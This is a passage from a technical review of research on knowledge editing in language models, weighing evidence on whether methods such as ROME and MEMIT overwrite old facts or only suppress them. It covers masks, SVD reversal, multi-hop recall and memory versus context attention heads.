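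The LLaMA-3.2 figures are harder to interpret. In a sample of 1,000 facts, the unedited model gave the original answer an average probability of about 0.0025%, and the edited model gave the new answer about 0.02%. Either the model did not know many of these facts, or the researchers scored tokens that it would not normally produce. So in many cases, a "reversal" may mean only that one very improbable word became more likely than another. The match between the top words of the masked and unedited models is better evidence here because it doesn't depend on those two words.

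The mask prunes the matrix unevenly. In GPT-2 XL, most of the 1,600 output dimensions keep over 90% of their weights, but five lose more than 40%, and dimension 214 loses 74.6%. Each output dimension is one coordinate of the residual stream. Many unrelated edits therefore seem to rely on the same few coordinates to reach later layers. In both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2, editing shifted the values of the five most heavily pruned coordinates after the edited layer, and the mask moved them back.

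The mask's success on new facts is good evidence that many edits have something in common. Ordinary pruning can also reverse the edits, but it has to remove more weights. With the mask applied, the remaining network can favour the original answer again, but this doesn't show where that answer was stored.

### From the edited layer to late attention

To see what the edits do in later layers, Holmov and colleagues applied direct logit attribution to the MLP and attention modules. They compared original answers in the unedited models with new answers in the edited ones, averaging over 1,000 facts.

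In GPT-2 XL, the MLP contribution at the layer that ROME edits rose 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55. Adding 0.13 to a word's logit multiplies its odds against an unaffected word by 1.14, and adding 4.55 multiplies them by about 95. Attention contributions increased sharply in the following layers. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer changed only modestly, but attention contributions rose steeply much later, in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produced comparable increases in layers 25 to 35 of GPT-2 XL and 17 to 22 of LLaMA-3.2. In both models, the masks eliminated or greatly reduced the late attention increases.

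A related effect appears when edits accumulate. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) made 10,000 successive edits with AlphaEdit to layers 4 to 8 of a Llama model. The outputs of those layers came to dominate the vector after the final layer, which let them override information from the rest of the network. The paper calls this "importance hacking".

Holmov and colleagues call their result over-attention, but they measured something different from Wang and colleagues. If the edit doubles the useful signal at "Tower", a head's contribution doubles even when the head attends to "Tower" as much as before. The rise in layers 19 to 21 therefore shows that late attention contributes more to the new answer, but not necessarily that it attends more to the subject.

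Holmov and colleagues' claim that MLP modules beyond the edited layer continue to process the original fact has less support. They infer this because MLP contributions there followed broadly similar paths for original answers in the unedited model and new answers in the edited one. But late MLPs that simply boosted whichever answer had reached the final position would also produce similar paths. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited model had an increase in MLP contributions in layers 20 to 22, just after the increase in attention, and the mask removed both. The researchers attribute the MLP increase to over-attention, which is plausible, but it means that these MLPs responded to the new answer.

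After a MEMIT edit, the edited MLP layers of GPT-2 XL contributed more to both the new and the original answer than the same layers had contributed to the original answer before the edit. Part of this larger contribution may therefore support words of the right type, such as cities in general. A contribution that raises the scores of Rome and Paris equally does not affect the choice between them, so the 35-fold increase probably overstates how much the edit favors the new answer.

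### Editing with the mask in place

If the weights under the mask are essential to editing, ROME should succeed less often without them. Holmov and colleagues kept the trained mask active while ROME computed new edits, and the success rate dropped from 98% to 38%, consistently across relations. They conclude that edits need the mechanism the mask targets and that ROME cannot easily bypass it.

The test shows that ROME relies heavily on these weights, but the result has a simpler explanation than attention. A mask that deletes a tenth of the edited module's weights, concentrated in certain output dimensions, can prevent the module from producing v*. The edit would then fail regardless of what later attention did. A random mask with the same number of zeros in each output dimension would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

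Wang and colleagues tested attention weights more directly with their restricted edits. They left the edited matrix intact and only stopped the search from exploiting attention weights, and about half of the facts still reached a probability above 95%. Edits thus appear to depend strongly on what the edited module writes, while only some also need heads to attend more to the subject. Every edit still needs attention to carry the new answer to the final position.

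### The same pattern without a weight change

In *The Anatomy of an Edit* (March 2026), Cao, Wang and Schütze compared GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B before and after four kinds of edit. Three of them, ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning, change the weights. The fourth, IKE, puts the new fact into the prompt with 16 worked examples and leaves the weights unchanged.

For each module, they calculated how much its output changes the log-probability of a word y at the final position:

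C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

Here h is the residual stream just before the module adds its output c. They subtracted each module's score in the unedited model from its score in the edited one and averaged the differences. For each method, they used about 50 successful and 50 failed edits, all to facts that the unedited model had stated correctly.

In successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the increase in support for o*. MLP modules added little support for o* in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B. In the middle layers, attention and MLP modules both reduced support for o.

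The finding on attention agrees with Holmov and colleagues, but the finding on MLPs seems to contradict their claim that these modules preserve the original fact. The contradiction may come from the choice of measure. A score based on log-probabilities depends on the residual stream that a module adds to, so it can change even when the module's output does not. Suppose that Paris and Rome are the only possible words and that an MLP module always adds 1 logit to Rome:

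| | Logits before the module (Paris, Rome) | Probability of Paris before | Probability of Paris after | C(Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3, 1 | 88.1% | 73.1% | −0.19 |
| Edited model | 1, 3 | 11.9% | 4.7% | −0.92 |

After the edit, the module appears to suppress Paris about five times as strongly, although it does exactly what it did before. The MLPs in Cao and colleagues' study may also have changed their outputs, because earlier layers gave them different inputs. But the scores do not show this, and even a real change in output on this prompt would not change the modules' weights or any fact stored in them.

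The IKE results show the same thing with real data, since Cao and colleagues report qualitatively similar trends for all four methods. IKE does not change any weights, so the original fact must be as intact as before, yet support for the original answer falls in much the same way. The original fact can therefore survive completely even when scores for o fall. Lower scores also give no reason to think that ROME and MEMIT suppress the fact by a special mechanism, because the pattern may accompany any change of answer.

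Cao and colleagues call their attribution method "purely observational" because it calculates scores without altering the computation. The method therefore cannot show that an edit would fail if late attention behaved differently. In a separate experiment on 120 CounterFact facts, they left the weights unedited and shifted module outputs towards those typical of the new answer. Shifting attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL produced the new answer in 98.3% of cases, while shifting MLP outputs in the same layers produced it in 3.3%. In layers 13 to 31 of LLaMA2-7B, the figures were 94.2% and 0%. Changing attention outputs is thus enough to produce a new answer, though ROME edits could still work partly by other means.

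### Reconciling the two accounts

The late heads that Xie and colleagues studied write the old answer, whereas the late attention in these other studies writes the new one, but the prompts also differed. Xie and colleagues tested these heads only in runs where a preceding text had brought the old answer back. Holmov and colleagues used ordinary prompts on which the edit nearly always succeeded, as did Cao and colleagues for the three methods that change weights.

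The simplest reconciliation is that late attention carries whichever answer the input favours. In the example above, the vector at "Tower" supplied a late head with 4 logits for Paris and 6 for Rome. If preceding text weakens the edit's write so that the vector supplies 4 for Paris and 3 for Rome, the same head will favour Paris with its weight unchanged at 0.6. The head might also read an answer from the preceding text. Neither case requires a separate set of heads for the old fact.

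The results for IKE fit this reading, because late attention promoted the new answer there too, with the new fact only in the prompt. Park and colleagues give an example in which the original answer returned. After an edit to Tim Cook's employer, they put the question "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" before the prompt. The word "iPhone" received the most attention, and the logit lens showed the original answer, "Apple", gradually emerging in the later layers. This is one example, but their broader results also suggest that a text must point fairly specifically to the old answer to bring it back. When words linked to the old answer came before the prompt, MEMIT's success dropped mainly if those words were rare. With common ones, it was still 88.0%.

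None of these papers tests whether the same heads carry both answers. Holmov and colleagues and Cao and colleagues report attention by layer, not by head. Wang and colleagues examine heads, selected by how strongly each attends to the subject, but do not check whether the same heads write the old answer after a preceding text.

The main heads that Xie and colleagues found in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct are in layers 23 to 31 of 32, between 72% and 97% of the way through the model. For ROME edits in LLaMA-3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the increase in attention came in layers 19 to 21, between 68% and 75%. The two ranges barely overlap, which could mean that different heads are involved or just that the models differ, so the layers are only a rough clue.

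A direct test would use one edited model and record how much every late head adds to Paris and to Rome, with and without the preceding text. If the same heads switch from one answer to the other, late attention carries both answers, and finding "Paris" there is weak evidence about where the model stores the fact. If some heads add more to Paris in both conditions but are outweighed on the plain question, there would be a much stronger case that the old fact survives and the edit only suppresses it.

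## The old fact in the edited matrix and in untouched layers

If an edit only suppresses the old fact, some of the model's weights must still encode it. These weights could be in the edited matrix or in layers that the edit didn't change. In one sense, the edited matrix keeps its old contents, because it is the sum W' = W + ΔW and anyone who knows ΔW can subtract it to recover the original weights. A more informative test removes the edit without using the original weights and checks what the model then answers.

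### Removing the strongest components

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies singular value decomposition, which Xie and colleagues applied to attention heads, to the whole edited matrix. This splits the matrix into components ranked from strongest to weakest by their singular values. A ROME edit adds a rank-one term, which has to be strong enough to overcome the model's support for the old answer. If this term is stronger than anything else in the matrix, it should appear as the first component. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues therefore deleted the first k components and kept the rest, which requires no training and no information about the edited fact.

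The test used 310 ROME edits from 31 CounterFact relations, with one edit per model. An edit counted as reversed if the model's next token matched that of the unedited model. The table gives the percentage of edits reversed. The similarity column shows how closely the first component matched the edit, measured by the largest cosine between their rows.

| Model | Similarity | Reversed with k = 1 | Best reversal | Edited output remaining |
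|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.98 | 87.1 | 94.5 (k = 11) | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 0.77 | 32.3 | 80.0 (k = 14) | 2.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.20 | 5.5 | 80.0 (k = 15) | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | below 0.77 | 31.9 | 62.9 (k = 10) | 27.4 |

The method removes the new answer more reliably than it restores the old output. For about 18% of the edits in GPT-J, the model then gave neither the new answer nor the old output. The probabilities of all other words also moved back towards their original values. Their KL divergence from the unedited model fell from 6.04 to 0.01 in GPT-2 XL, but only from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen2.5.

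Reversing an edit's output does not always recover a fact. Qwen2.5 originally continued "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with "the age of 8". The edit changed this to London, and deleting the top components brought back "the age of 8". The paper's measure counts this as a success, although neither the original nor the restored output gives a place of death. In another example, LLaMA3 originally wrote that Tim Tebow plays "for the New York Mets", and after the reversal it wrote "for the New York Jets", which begins with the same tokens but names a different team.

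### Why the method works less cleanly on newer models

The first component matches the edit only if the edit is strong compared with what the matrix already contained. Suppose the old matrix has components with singular values of 5, 3 and 2, and the edit adds a component at right angles to all three. If the edit has size 20, it becomes the first component, and deleting that component removes exactly the edit. If the edit has size 4, it becomes the second component, so deleting only the first removes the strongest part of the old matrix and leaves the edit intact. Deleting the first two removes both. Real edits are rarely at right angles to the old components, so the components of the edited matrix usually mix the edit with old content.

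LLaMA3 resembles the case with size 4. The similarity is higher for the second to fourth components than for the first, and the share of reversed edits rises from 5.5% with one component deleted to 61.0% with four. This explanation is an inference, because Youssef and colleagues do not compare the size of the edits with the old singular values. *One Mask to Rule Them All* reports that the average size of a ROME weight change was 18.47 in GPT-2 XL and 3.91 in LLaMA-3.2 3B, which is consistent with this explanation, but the weights of the two models may also differ in scale.

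AlphaEdit's changes are even harder to isolate, because the method confines them to directions that should not disturb other facts. The best reversal rates were 81% in GPT-2 XL, after deleting 475 components, and 64% in LLaMA3, after deleting 2,162 of the 4,096 components in each edited matrix. For single MEMIT edits, the best rates were 55% in Qwen2.5 and 75% in Mistral-7B.

### What remains after the deletion

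Youssef and colleagues suggest that the weaker components of the edited matrix may still encode the original answer. But the answer could also come from other layers, once the edit no longer overrides them. After AlphaEdit edits, LLaMA3 could often produce the original answer without the strong components, since it did so in 64% of cases with more than half the components missing from all five edited matrices. This result doesn't show whether the remaining components were necessary.

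Such deletions also have little effect on the output of unedited models. The researchers deleted between 0 and 15 components from one matrix and, at each of these sixteen settings, had models continue the same 100 Wikipedia extracts by five tokens. The unedited GPT-J produced an average of only 1.37 different continuations per extract across the settings, compared with 2.46 after an edit. Either the top components of an ordinary matrix contribute little to such text, or other layers compensate for their absence.

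The edited matrix contains the new answer. In a separate experiment, Youssef and colleagues trained one layer of the model to name the new object from the edited matrix alone, using a fixed, meaningless input in place of a prompt. It succeeded for 99.4% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 91.2% in Qwen2.5. They did not train a decoder for the old object. The results of such a decoder would be hard to interpret, because a ROME edit adds a multiple of v* − Wk*, which includes the old output with a minus sign, so the decoder could read the old answer from the edit itself.

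### Reversing only some of the edits

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 edits to one model and then tried to reverse 50 of them. They multiply each entry of the strongest singular vectors by a trained factor between 0 and 1, then rescale the vectors to their former length. They assume the original model is unavailable, so they train the factors to match the output of the edited model without its strongest components.

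After the reversal, GPT-2 XL with ROME edits to CounterFact facts matched the unedited model's next token on 96% of the chosen facts, up from 21% before. On the other 50 facts, it kept its edited output in 74% of cases. For LLaMA3-8B, the figures were 76% and 84%. With MEMIT's multi-layer edits, they dropped to 59% and 55%.

Different edits therefore occupy partly separate entries of the strong components. This is evidence about where the edits are, but it reveals little about the old facts. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to write the target output into the model as a new edit. In LLaMA3-8B with ROME edits, this restored the unedited output for 76% of the chosen facts, the same share as shrinking existing entries.

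### Weights set to zero and weights restored

Setting the whole edited matrix to zero would show whether the old answer depends on it at all. A pruning comparison in *One Mask to Rule Them All* comes close to this test. Besides training a mask, Holmov and colleagues used simple rules to select weights in the edited matrix, then either set those weights to zero or restored their values from before the edit.

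Only zeroing weights can provide evidence that the old fact is stored elsewhere. Zeroing removes both the old and new contents, so any remaining support for the old answer must come from the other weights. Restoring weights puts the old contents back, and restoring all of them recreates the unedited model.

The researchers measured how much they had to prune before the original answer was more probable than the new one in about 90% of cases:

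- When they zeroed the weights that the edit had changed most, 30% was enough in both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2 3B.
- When they selected the largest weights of the edited matrix, they needed about 40% in GPT-2 XL and 50% in LLaMA-3.2, and zeroing worked far better than restoring.
- When they selected whole columns, they needed 90% to 100%.

Zeroing works better than restoring, even though restoring brings back some of the old contents, because the edit was computed so that the complete matrix, old weights included, produces v*. Zeroing a weight removes both its old and its new part, and so damages v* more. If the old answer had depended just as heavily on the same weights, zeroing would have damaged it too. The old answer evidently had other support, either in the rest of the matrix or in other layers.

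The result for whole columns helps to separate these two possibilities. The paper describes these weights as removed, which implies that they were set to zero. If so, the edited matrix could contribute almost nothing, yet the original answer still beat the new one in about 90% of cases. Other parts of the network must then favour the original answer.

For a ROME edit, this conclusion does not depend on the edit. The edited and unedited models differ in only one matrix, so setting it to zero makes them identical. The test therefore checks whether an unedited model still prefers the true answer to a false one with one MLP module disabled. That is a modest requirement, especially in LLaMA-3.2, where both answers had very low probabilities to begin with.

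### Redundant recall

Research on unedited models makes this result unsurprising. *The Hydra Effect* found that later modules compensate for ablated layers, which is known as self-repair. The finding still stands, but it is weak evidence for a second copy of the fact, because a later module can compensate either by adding more support for the answer or by cancelling less of it. Many researchers had taken self-repair as a sign that models can reach a fact by several routes.

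Hochman and colleagues found that another set of layers can usually do the same job, which is better evidence of redundancy. But a set of layers that can finish processing a subject doesn't necessarily contain a complete copy of each fact about it.

Holmov and colleagues begin by asking how a change to one matrix can override several redundant routes to the old answer. Part of the explanation is that ROME's search for v* makes the edit strong enough to outweigh the other routes on the editing prompt, even though those routes can remain intact.

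Redundancy also makes the pruning results harder to interpret. Zeroing the edited matrix may cause other components to compensate in ways they did not while the edit was in place, so the old answer can have more support after pruning than it had in the edited model.

### Questions that never name the edited subject

Researchers can use certain questions to test the untouched layers without changing more weights or putting the old answer in the prompt. In an example from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers Hartford when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers Madrid when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

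The edit formula suggests why. ROME and MEMIT compute their change for the key that the model produces at the word "Spain", but the question about Picasso doesn't contain that word, so the model has to work out the country first. Zhang and colleagues traced this process in the unedited GPT-J with the logit lens. At the final position, the unnamed intermediate subject (here, Spain) was most visible in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. By the time "Spain" appears there, the computation has passed layers 3 to 8, which MEMIT edits.

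The second step depends on the intermediate subject that the first step produces. Lowering the scores of that subject's tokens in the vector at the final position in layers 17 to 19 made the final answer less probable, while lowering the score of an unrelated word had no significant effect.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that deeper MLP modules retrieve the final answer, but their evidence is weaker. They removed the intermediate subject from an MLP module's output and then read the probability of the final answer from that same output, with no computation in between. The change in probability could simply be due to overlap between the vectors for "Spain" and "Madrid", and it does not rule out retrieval by attention heads.

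The answers of edited models are more convincing evidence. The researchers edited GPT-J with PMET and tested it on questions from MQuAKE, each of which chains two to four facts. They also tested their own method, IFMET, which edits early MLP modules as usual and then edits deeper ones with a two-step prompt. The table gives percentages for the 786 questions in which the edited fact comes late in the chain.

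| Model | New final answer | Old final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0 | 44.3 |
| PMET | 6.5 | 41.9 |
| IFMET | 33.4 | 24.3 |

PMET left these answers almost unchanged. When the edited fact came first in the chain, PMET reduced the frequency of the old answer from 38.4% to 23.6%. On a separate set of two-step questions, models edited with PMET gave the correct new answer 64.3% of the time when the edited fact was the first step, but only 2.9% of the time when it was the second.

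This is the best evidence so far that the old fact remains in use outside the edited layers. The model could have skipped the second step by linking Picasso directly to Madrid, but such shortcuts are unlikely to explain a gap this large. So the later layers must contain some form of the link between Spain and Madrid, which the edit did not change.

One result fits the explanation poorly. If the model writes out its reasoning, the word "Spain" should appear in the text and activate the edit. Yet when prompted to reason step by step, models edited with PMET still gave the old answer to 43.2% of the questions with a late edited fact. GPT-J, a small model from 2021, may not have written out the steps properly, or the edit may have failed even when the country was named. The overall scores don't show which of these happened.

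IFMET's success depended on both of its additions, editing deeper modules and using a two-step prompt. On a subset of the questions, its accuracy was 28.4%, compared with 15.9% for PMET. Editing the deeper modules with an ordinary one-step prompt gave 17.7%, and applying the two-step prompt to early modules gave 15.1%. So deeper edits can change the second step, but this doesn't prove that the old fact was in the same modules.

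### Newer tests of two-step recall

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, tested the second step more directly in unedited models. They replaced the intermediate subject's representation at the final position with another subject's. For example, when the prompt is about the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, replacing France with China should change the answer to the renminbi. These replacements produced the expected answer in 85.4% of cases in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and 97.3% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The later layers evidently carry out the second step for whichever subject is represented at the final position.

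In the LLaMA model's correct answers, the intermediate subject first became readable at the final position in layer 13 of 32 on average, and the final answer in layer 19. But the intermediate subject was already readable in layer 6 at the end of the phrase that describes the country. AlphaEdit changes layers 4 to 8 in this model, so timing alone can't explain why early edits fail here. The key at the end of that phrase comes from a word such as "citizen" and may differ too much from the key for "Spain" to trigger the full write.

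Yao and colleagues also compared ROME with WISE, a method that adds an edited copy of the weights in a late layer. ROME did worse when the edited fact was the second step, and WISE did worse when it was the first. This is what one would expect if the model retrieves the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones. The opposite pattern is hard to explain by a general weakness of edited models at two-step questions.

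Their own method, CaKE, trains small additions to the weights in all layers, using tasks that require the model to reason with the new fact. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on one version of MQuAKE, in per cent:

| Method | Single steps correct | Whole question correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.0 | 27.0 |
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 |
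| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 |

CaKE's lead supports the idea that edits need to reach more of the network, although its training tasks also differ from those of the other methods. The low scores of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit do not measure how often the old fact returns, because a wrong answer is not always the old one. After an edit that made the baseball player Eddie Mathews a British citizen, Yao and colleagues asked for the capital of his country. The MEMIT model answered Moscow and the AlphaEdit model answered Birmingham, but the old answer was Washington. The unedited model also got most of the full questions wrong, so part of the problem is that the model is generally weak at combining facts.

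In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual MLP neurons behind multi-step recall in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. On their account, intermediate subjects activate "query neurons", which in turn activate "value neurons" that promote the answer. The ACE method edits both the query layers and the value layers, and its accuracy on multi-step questions exceeded PMET's by 9.44% in GPT-J and 37.46% in Qwen3-8B. Leaving out the value layers reduced performance by 40.45%, and leaving out the query layers by 16.51%.

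Yang and colleagues also set 1% of the neurons to zero, choosing those that mattered most for a type of fact such as nationality or capital. Accuracy on related questions fell by more than 90%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 9.47% in GPT-J and 8.19% in Qwen3-8B. This shows that recall relies on the chosen neurons, but not that each one stores particular facts, because zeroing neurons that promote capitals in general would have the same effect.

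The paper's ranking of layers is less reliable. For languages, capitals, authors and sports teams, the nine most important attention layers in GPT-J have the same layer numbers as the nine most important MLP layers. Such a match is unlikely and may indicate an error in the table. The ranking is therefore poor evidence for the paper's claim that attention layers also store knowledge.

### Attention weights as a store

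Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing Knowledge Updates* that attention weights store facts. They repeated causal tracing in Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts and found that MLP modules had their strongest effect at the last subject token in the middle layers, while attention had a strong effect on the subject's tokens in about the first five layers. If attention weights do store facts, every edit confined to MLP modules leaves part of the old fact in place.

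Choe and colleagues found a similar role for early attention in Qwen models, but their ablations gave mixed results. Causal tracing cannot establish this role, because restoring an attention output also restores any information it carried from other tokens. Early attention may only combine "Eiffel" and "Tower" into a single name, which an MLP module then links to Paris, and restoring the attention output would still help the model answer.

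Liu and colleagues built an editing method, IntAttn-Edit, on their interpretation. It treats the output matrix of an attention module as a second memory. The key is the combined result of the heads before that matrix, and the value is the module's output. The method computes a MEMIT-style change for both kinds of module and scales the two changes by their shares of the causal effect:

MLP: W + (1 − α)ΔW  Attention: W + αΔW

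The attention modules' share, α, was 0.3 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 in Mistral-7B. The edits covered MLP layers 4 to 8 in both models, plus attention layers 2 to 4 in Qwen and 3 to 6 in Mistral.

The table compares the method's scores with MEMIT's, in per cent, after batches of 500 edits. Portability is accuracy on related questions that depend on the new fact.

| Model and dataset | Success, MEMIT | Success, IntAttn-Edit | Portability, MEMIT | Portability, IntAttn-Edit |
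|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 91.1 | 92.1 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | 83.6 | 86.2 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WikiData counterfact | 72.2 | 77.8 | 43.1 | 46.0 |

The improvements were mostly small, and the largest gain in success was in Mistral, where attention supposedly holds only a tenth of the knowledge. Shifting more of the change to attention eventually reduced both success and portability. Changing more matrices might also help for reasons unrelated to where the old fact was stored.

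Liu and colleagues attribute the shortcomings of MLP-only edits to outdated knowledge left in attention weights, but they did not measure how often edited models give the old answer. Running Xie and colleagues' probes on models edited with MEMIT and with IntAttn-Edit would test this claim. If early attention holds much of the old fact, the old answer should return less often after IntAttn-Edit than after MEMIT.

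Even then, the method would not edit the late attention heads that Geva et al. and Xie et al. linked to the answers, because it changes no attention layer above the sixth.

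## Do the late heads recall the old answer or copy it from the prompt?

In Xie and colleagues' tests, the late heads that write the old answer do so after text that already contains it. This text repeats the answer, names it in a question or summarises its encyclopedia entry. If a late head writes "Apple" at the end of "Tim Cook is employed by", it may have drawn on a stored link between Cook and Apple or copied a word that appears ten times just before the prompt. Ablating the head does not show which happened, because "Apple" becomes less probable in both cases.

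### How attention heads copy

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the best-known copying mechanism, which uses two attention heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each token's vector. The second, called an induction head, uses this information to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises that token's score. For example, if a text contains A followed by B and later A again, the induction head predicts B. This works even for pairs that never occurred in training, so copying doesn't require a stored fact.

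Some of Xie and colleagues' questions fit this pattern exactly. For example, "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?" contains "created by Microsoft", and the prompt that follows ends in "created by". The list of ten Apples doesn't fit, because nothing in it connects "by" with "Apple". To copy from the list, a head would have to follow a looser rule, such as attending to any company name when the answer should be an employer.

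The same head can also serve both purposes. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examined two heads that attend to a country's name and pass information to the final position when the prompt asks for its capital. The matrices of L9H8 help map the country to its capital, but those of L10H0 do not. L10H0 is also active in tasks whose answers depend only on the prompt, and it seems to amplify whichever answer is already strong in the residual stream. Both heads could score highly on Xie and colleagues' measure, which records only how strongly a head's output points to the old answer.

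### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tried to separate the heads in unedited models that use the prompt from those that use stored memory. They put a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" before a question about Poland's capital. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries with other countries' capitals. Pythia-1.4b gave the city from the prompt in 26% of cases and the memorised capital in 43%.

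They used direct logit attribution to find a "memory head" (L15H7), which favoured the memorised city, and an "in-context head", which favoured the one in the prompt. When they multiplied the memory head's value vectors by −0.7, which reverses the head's contribution instead of just removing it, the model gave the prompt's city in 86.2% of cases and the memorised one in only 4%. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorised answers to only 50%.

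The memory head may be specific to geography. Many of its strongest singular vectors decode to geographical words, and the same intervention failed on CounterFact, where it produced more answers that were neither memorised nor in the prompt.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, divided heads into memory heads and context heads, a division that generalised better. They identified both groups using questions about capitals, then set one group or the other to zero. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-2 XL gave each kind of answer, including for three relations they had not used to find the heads.

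| Relation | Memorised answer, all heads | Memorised answer, without context heads | Prompt's answer, all heads | Prompt's answer, without memory heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 59.2 | 97.9 | 40.8 | 68.9 |
| Official language | 42.2 | 74.4 | 57.8 | 74.8 |
| Country | 37.2 | 50.9 | 62.8 | 75.7 |
| Continent | 41.5 | 53.1 | 58.5 | 66.7 |

The effects are smaller for the new relations, but they all go in the expected direction. Some late heads therefore copy from the prompt, or help other components do so, for several kinds of fact. This could explain why the heads that Xie and colleagues found write the old answer for so many unrelated facts.

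Another experiment by Jin and colleagues comes closer to the situation in an edited model. They gave GPT-2 XL one sentence with the correct capital and another with a false one, and the model gave the correct capital 97.6% of the time. They then blocked attention from the final position to different parts of the prompt. When only the false sentence preceded the question, the model drew the correct capital from the country's name. When the correct capital was also in the prompt, the model mostly copied it from there. So a model may copy an answer from the prompt even when it could recall it. This is good evidence for the copying objection, although Jin and colleagues' sentences stated the fact outright, which Xie and colleagues' preceding texts do not.

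In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) questioned what a memory head does, using 10,000 CounterFact facts in prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer in 96% of cases. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied about 70% of the total contribution in favour of the true answer. But both attended mainly to the word "Google" and lowered its score, while adding little to the score of "Apple". Multiplying their attention to that word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%.

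So a head can help the model output a stored answer without containing any part of the fact. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) proposes that such heads suppress copying in general, including the copying of true statements. If so, they would lower the old answer's score in Xie and colleagues' tests, where the old answer is the word available to copy from the prompt. But the heads that Xie and colleagues removed raise that score, so they behave more like the heads that copied "Google".

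### Later revisions

Newer studies make the two labels less certain, especially for larger models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings of Ortu and colleagues but found that the heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the LLaMA model that Xie and colleagues edited.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can depend on the kind of text in the prompt. They zeroed individual heads in a Gemma model, using prompts that contained either a single false sentence or a longer, coherent passage supporting the same false answer. Zeroing head L9H3 raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the passage. Two of the four heads with the largest effects in the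 single-sentence case reversed in this way.

Li and colleagues also found that the effects of removing several heads do not simply add up. After a coherent passage, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. This rose to 0.12 when they removed the most effective head and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but only to 0.14 when they removed the top ten. Xie and colleagues zeroed all their selected heads at once, so we can infer little from their result about what any one head does.

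The depth of the heads doesn't answer the question either. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiments with capitals on 31 models. Using the logit lens, they found a clear preference for either the memorised answer or the prompt's answer only in the second half of the network. We would therefore expect to find the old answer in late layers whether the model recalls it or copies it.

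Fouilhé and colleagues also found that repetition makes copying much more likely. In every Pythia model, stating the false capital twice instead of once raised the share of answers that followed the prompt to between 85% and 97%. The effect may be weaker with Xie and colleagues' repetition texts, which contain only the answer, not a statement about the subject.

### The reply from unlearned models

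Xie and colleagues' best reply to the copying objection comes from a different kind of model, one trained to forget a topic. They retrained LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct separately for each of 50 topics and kept questions that the retrained models refused to answer. They then used an automated search to find extra text that would make the model give the original answer. The final set had 50 questions on 26 topics. The model refused every question without the added text and answered when it was included.

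Most of the heads that wrote the original answer were again in later layers. Removing the top 5% of the selected singular vectors lowered the answer's average probability from 53.95% to 35.12%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 28.97%. The selection of vectors was as circular as in the edited models, and the selected vectors were again not compared with random ones.

Unlike in the earlier tests, the researchers did not build the added text from the old answer. But they searched for text that made the model produce that answer, so they could have found text that names it, contains fragments of it or uses closely related words. Such text would have passed the selection, which required only that the model refuse without the text and answer correctly with it. The paper reports no check for this. A simple one would be to search each text for the answer and its fragments. Researchers could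 also give the question and the added text to a model that had never learned about the topic. If that model answered correctly, the text must have revealed the answer.

Even with clean text, the result would apply only partly to edited models. A model can refuse a question even when its knowledge of the answer is intact, and the added text may only stop the refusal. Late heads would then write the answer as they do in ordinary recall. This would show that they can produce a supposedly forgotten answer with nothing to copy, but not that they do so after ROME replaces one answer with another. The added text also came after the question, so it could not have changed the vector at the subject's name, whereas text placed before an edited prompt can. A single text that restored the answers to many facts would be stronger evidence, because it could not contain all those answers.

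### Naming a third answer

A more direct test would use an answer that is neither the old one nor the new one. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, researchers could put text about Madrid before the prompt. If the late heads copy, they should promote "Madrid" after this text as strongly as they promote "Paris" after text about Paris. If they recall the old fact, they should promote "Madrid" only weakly.

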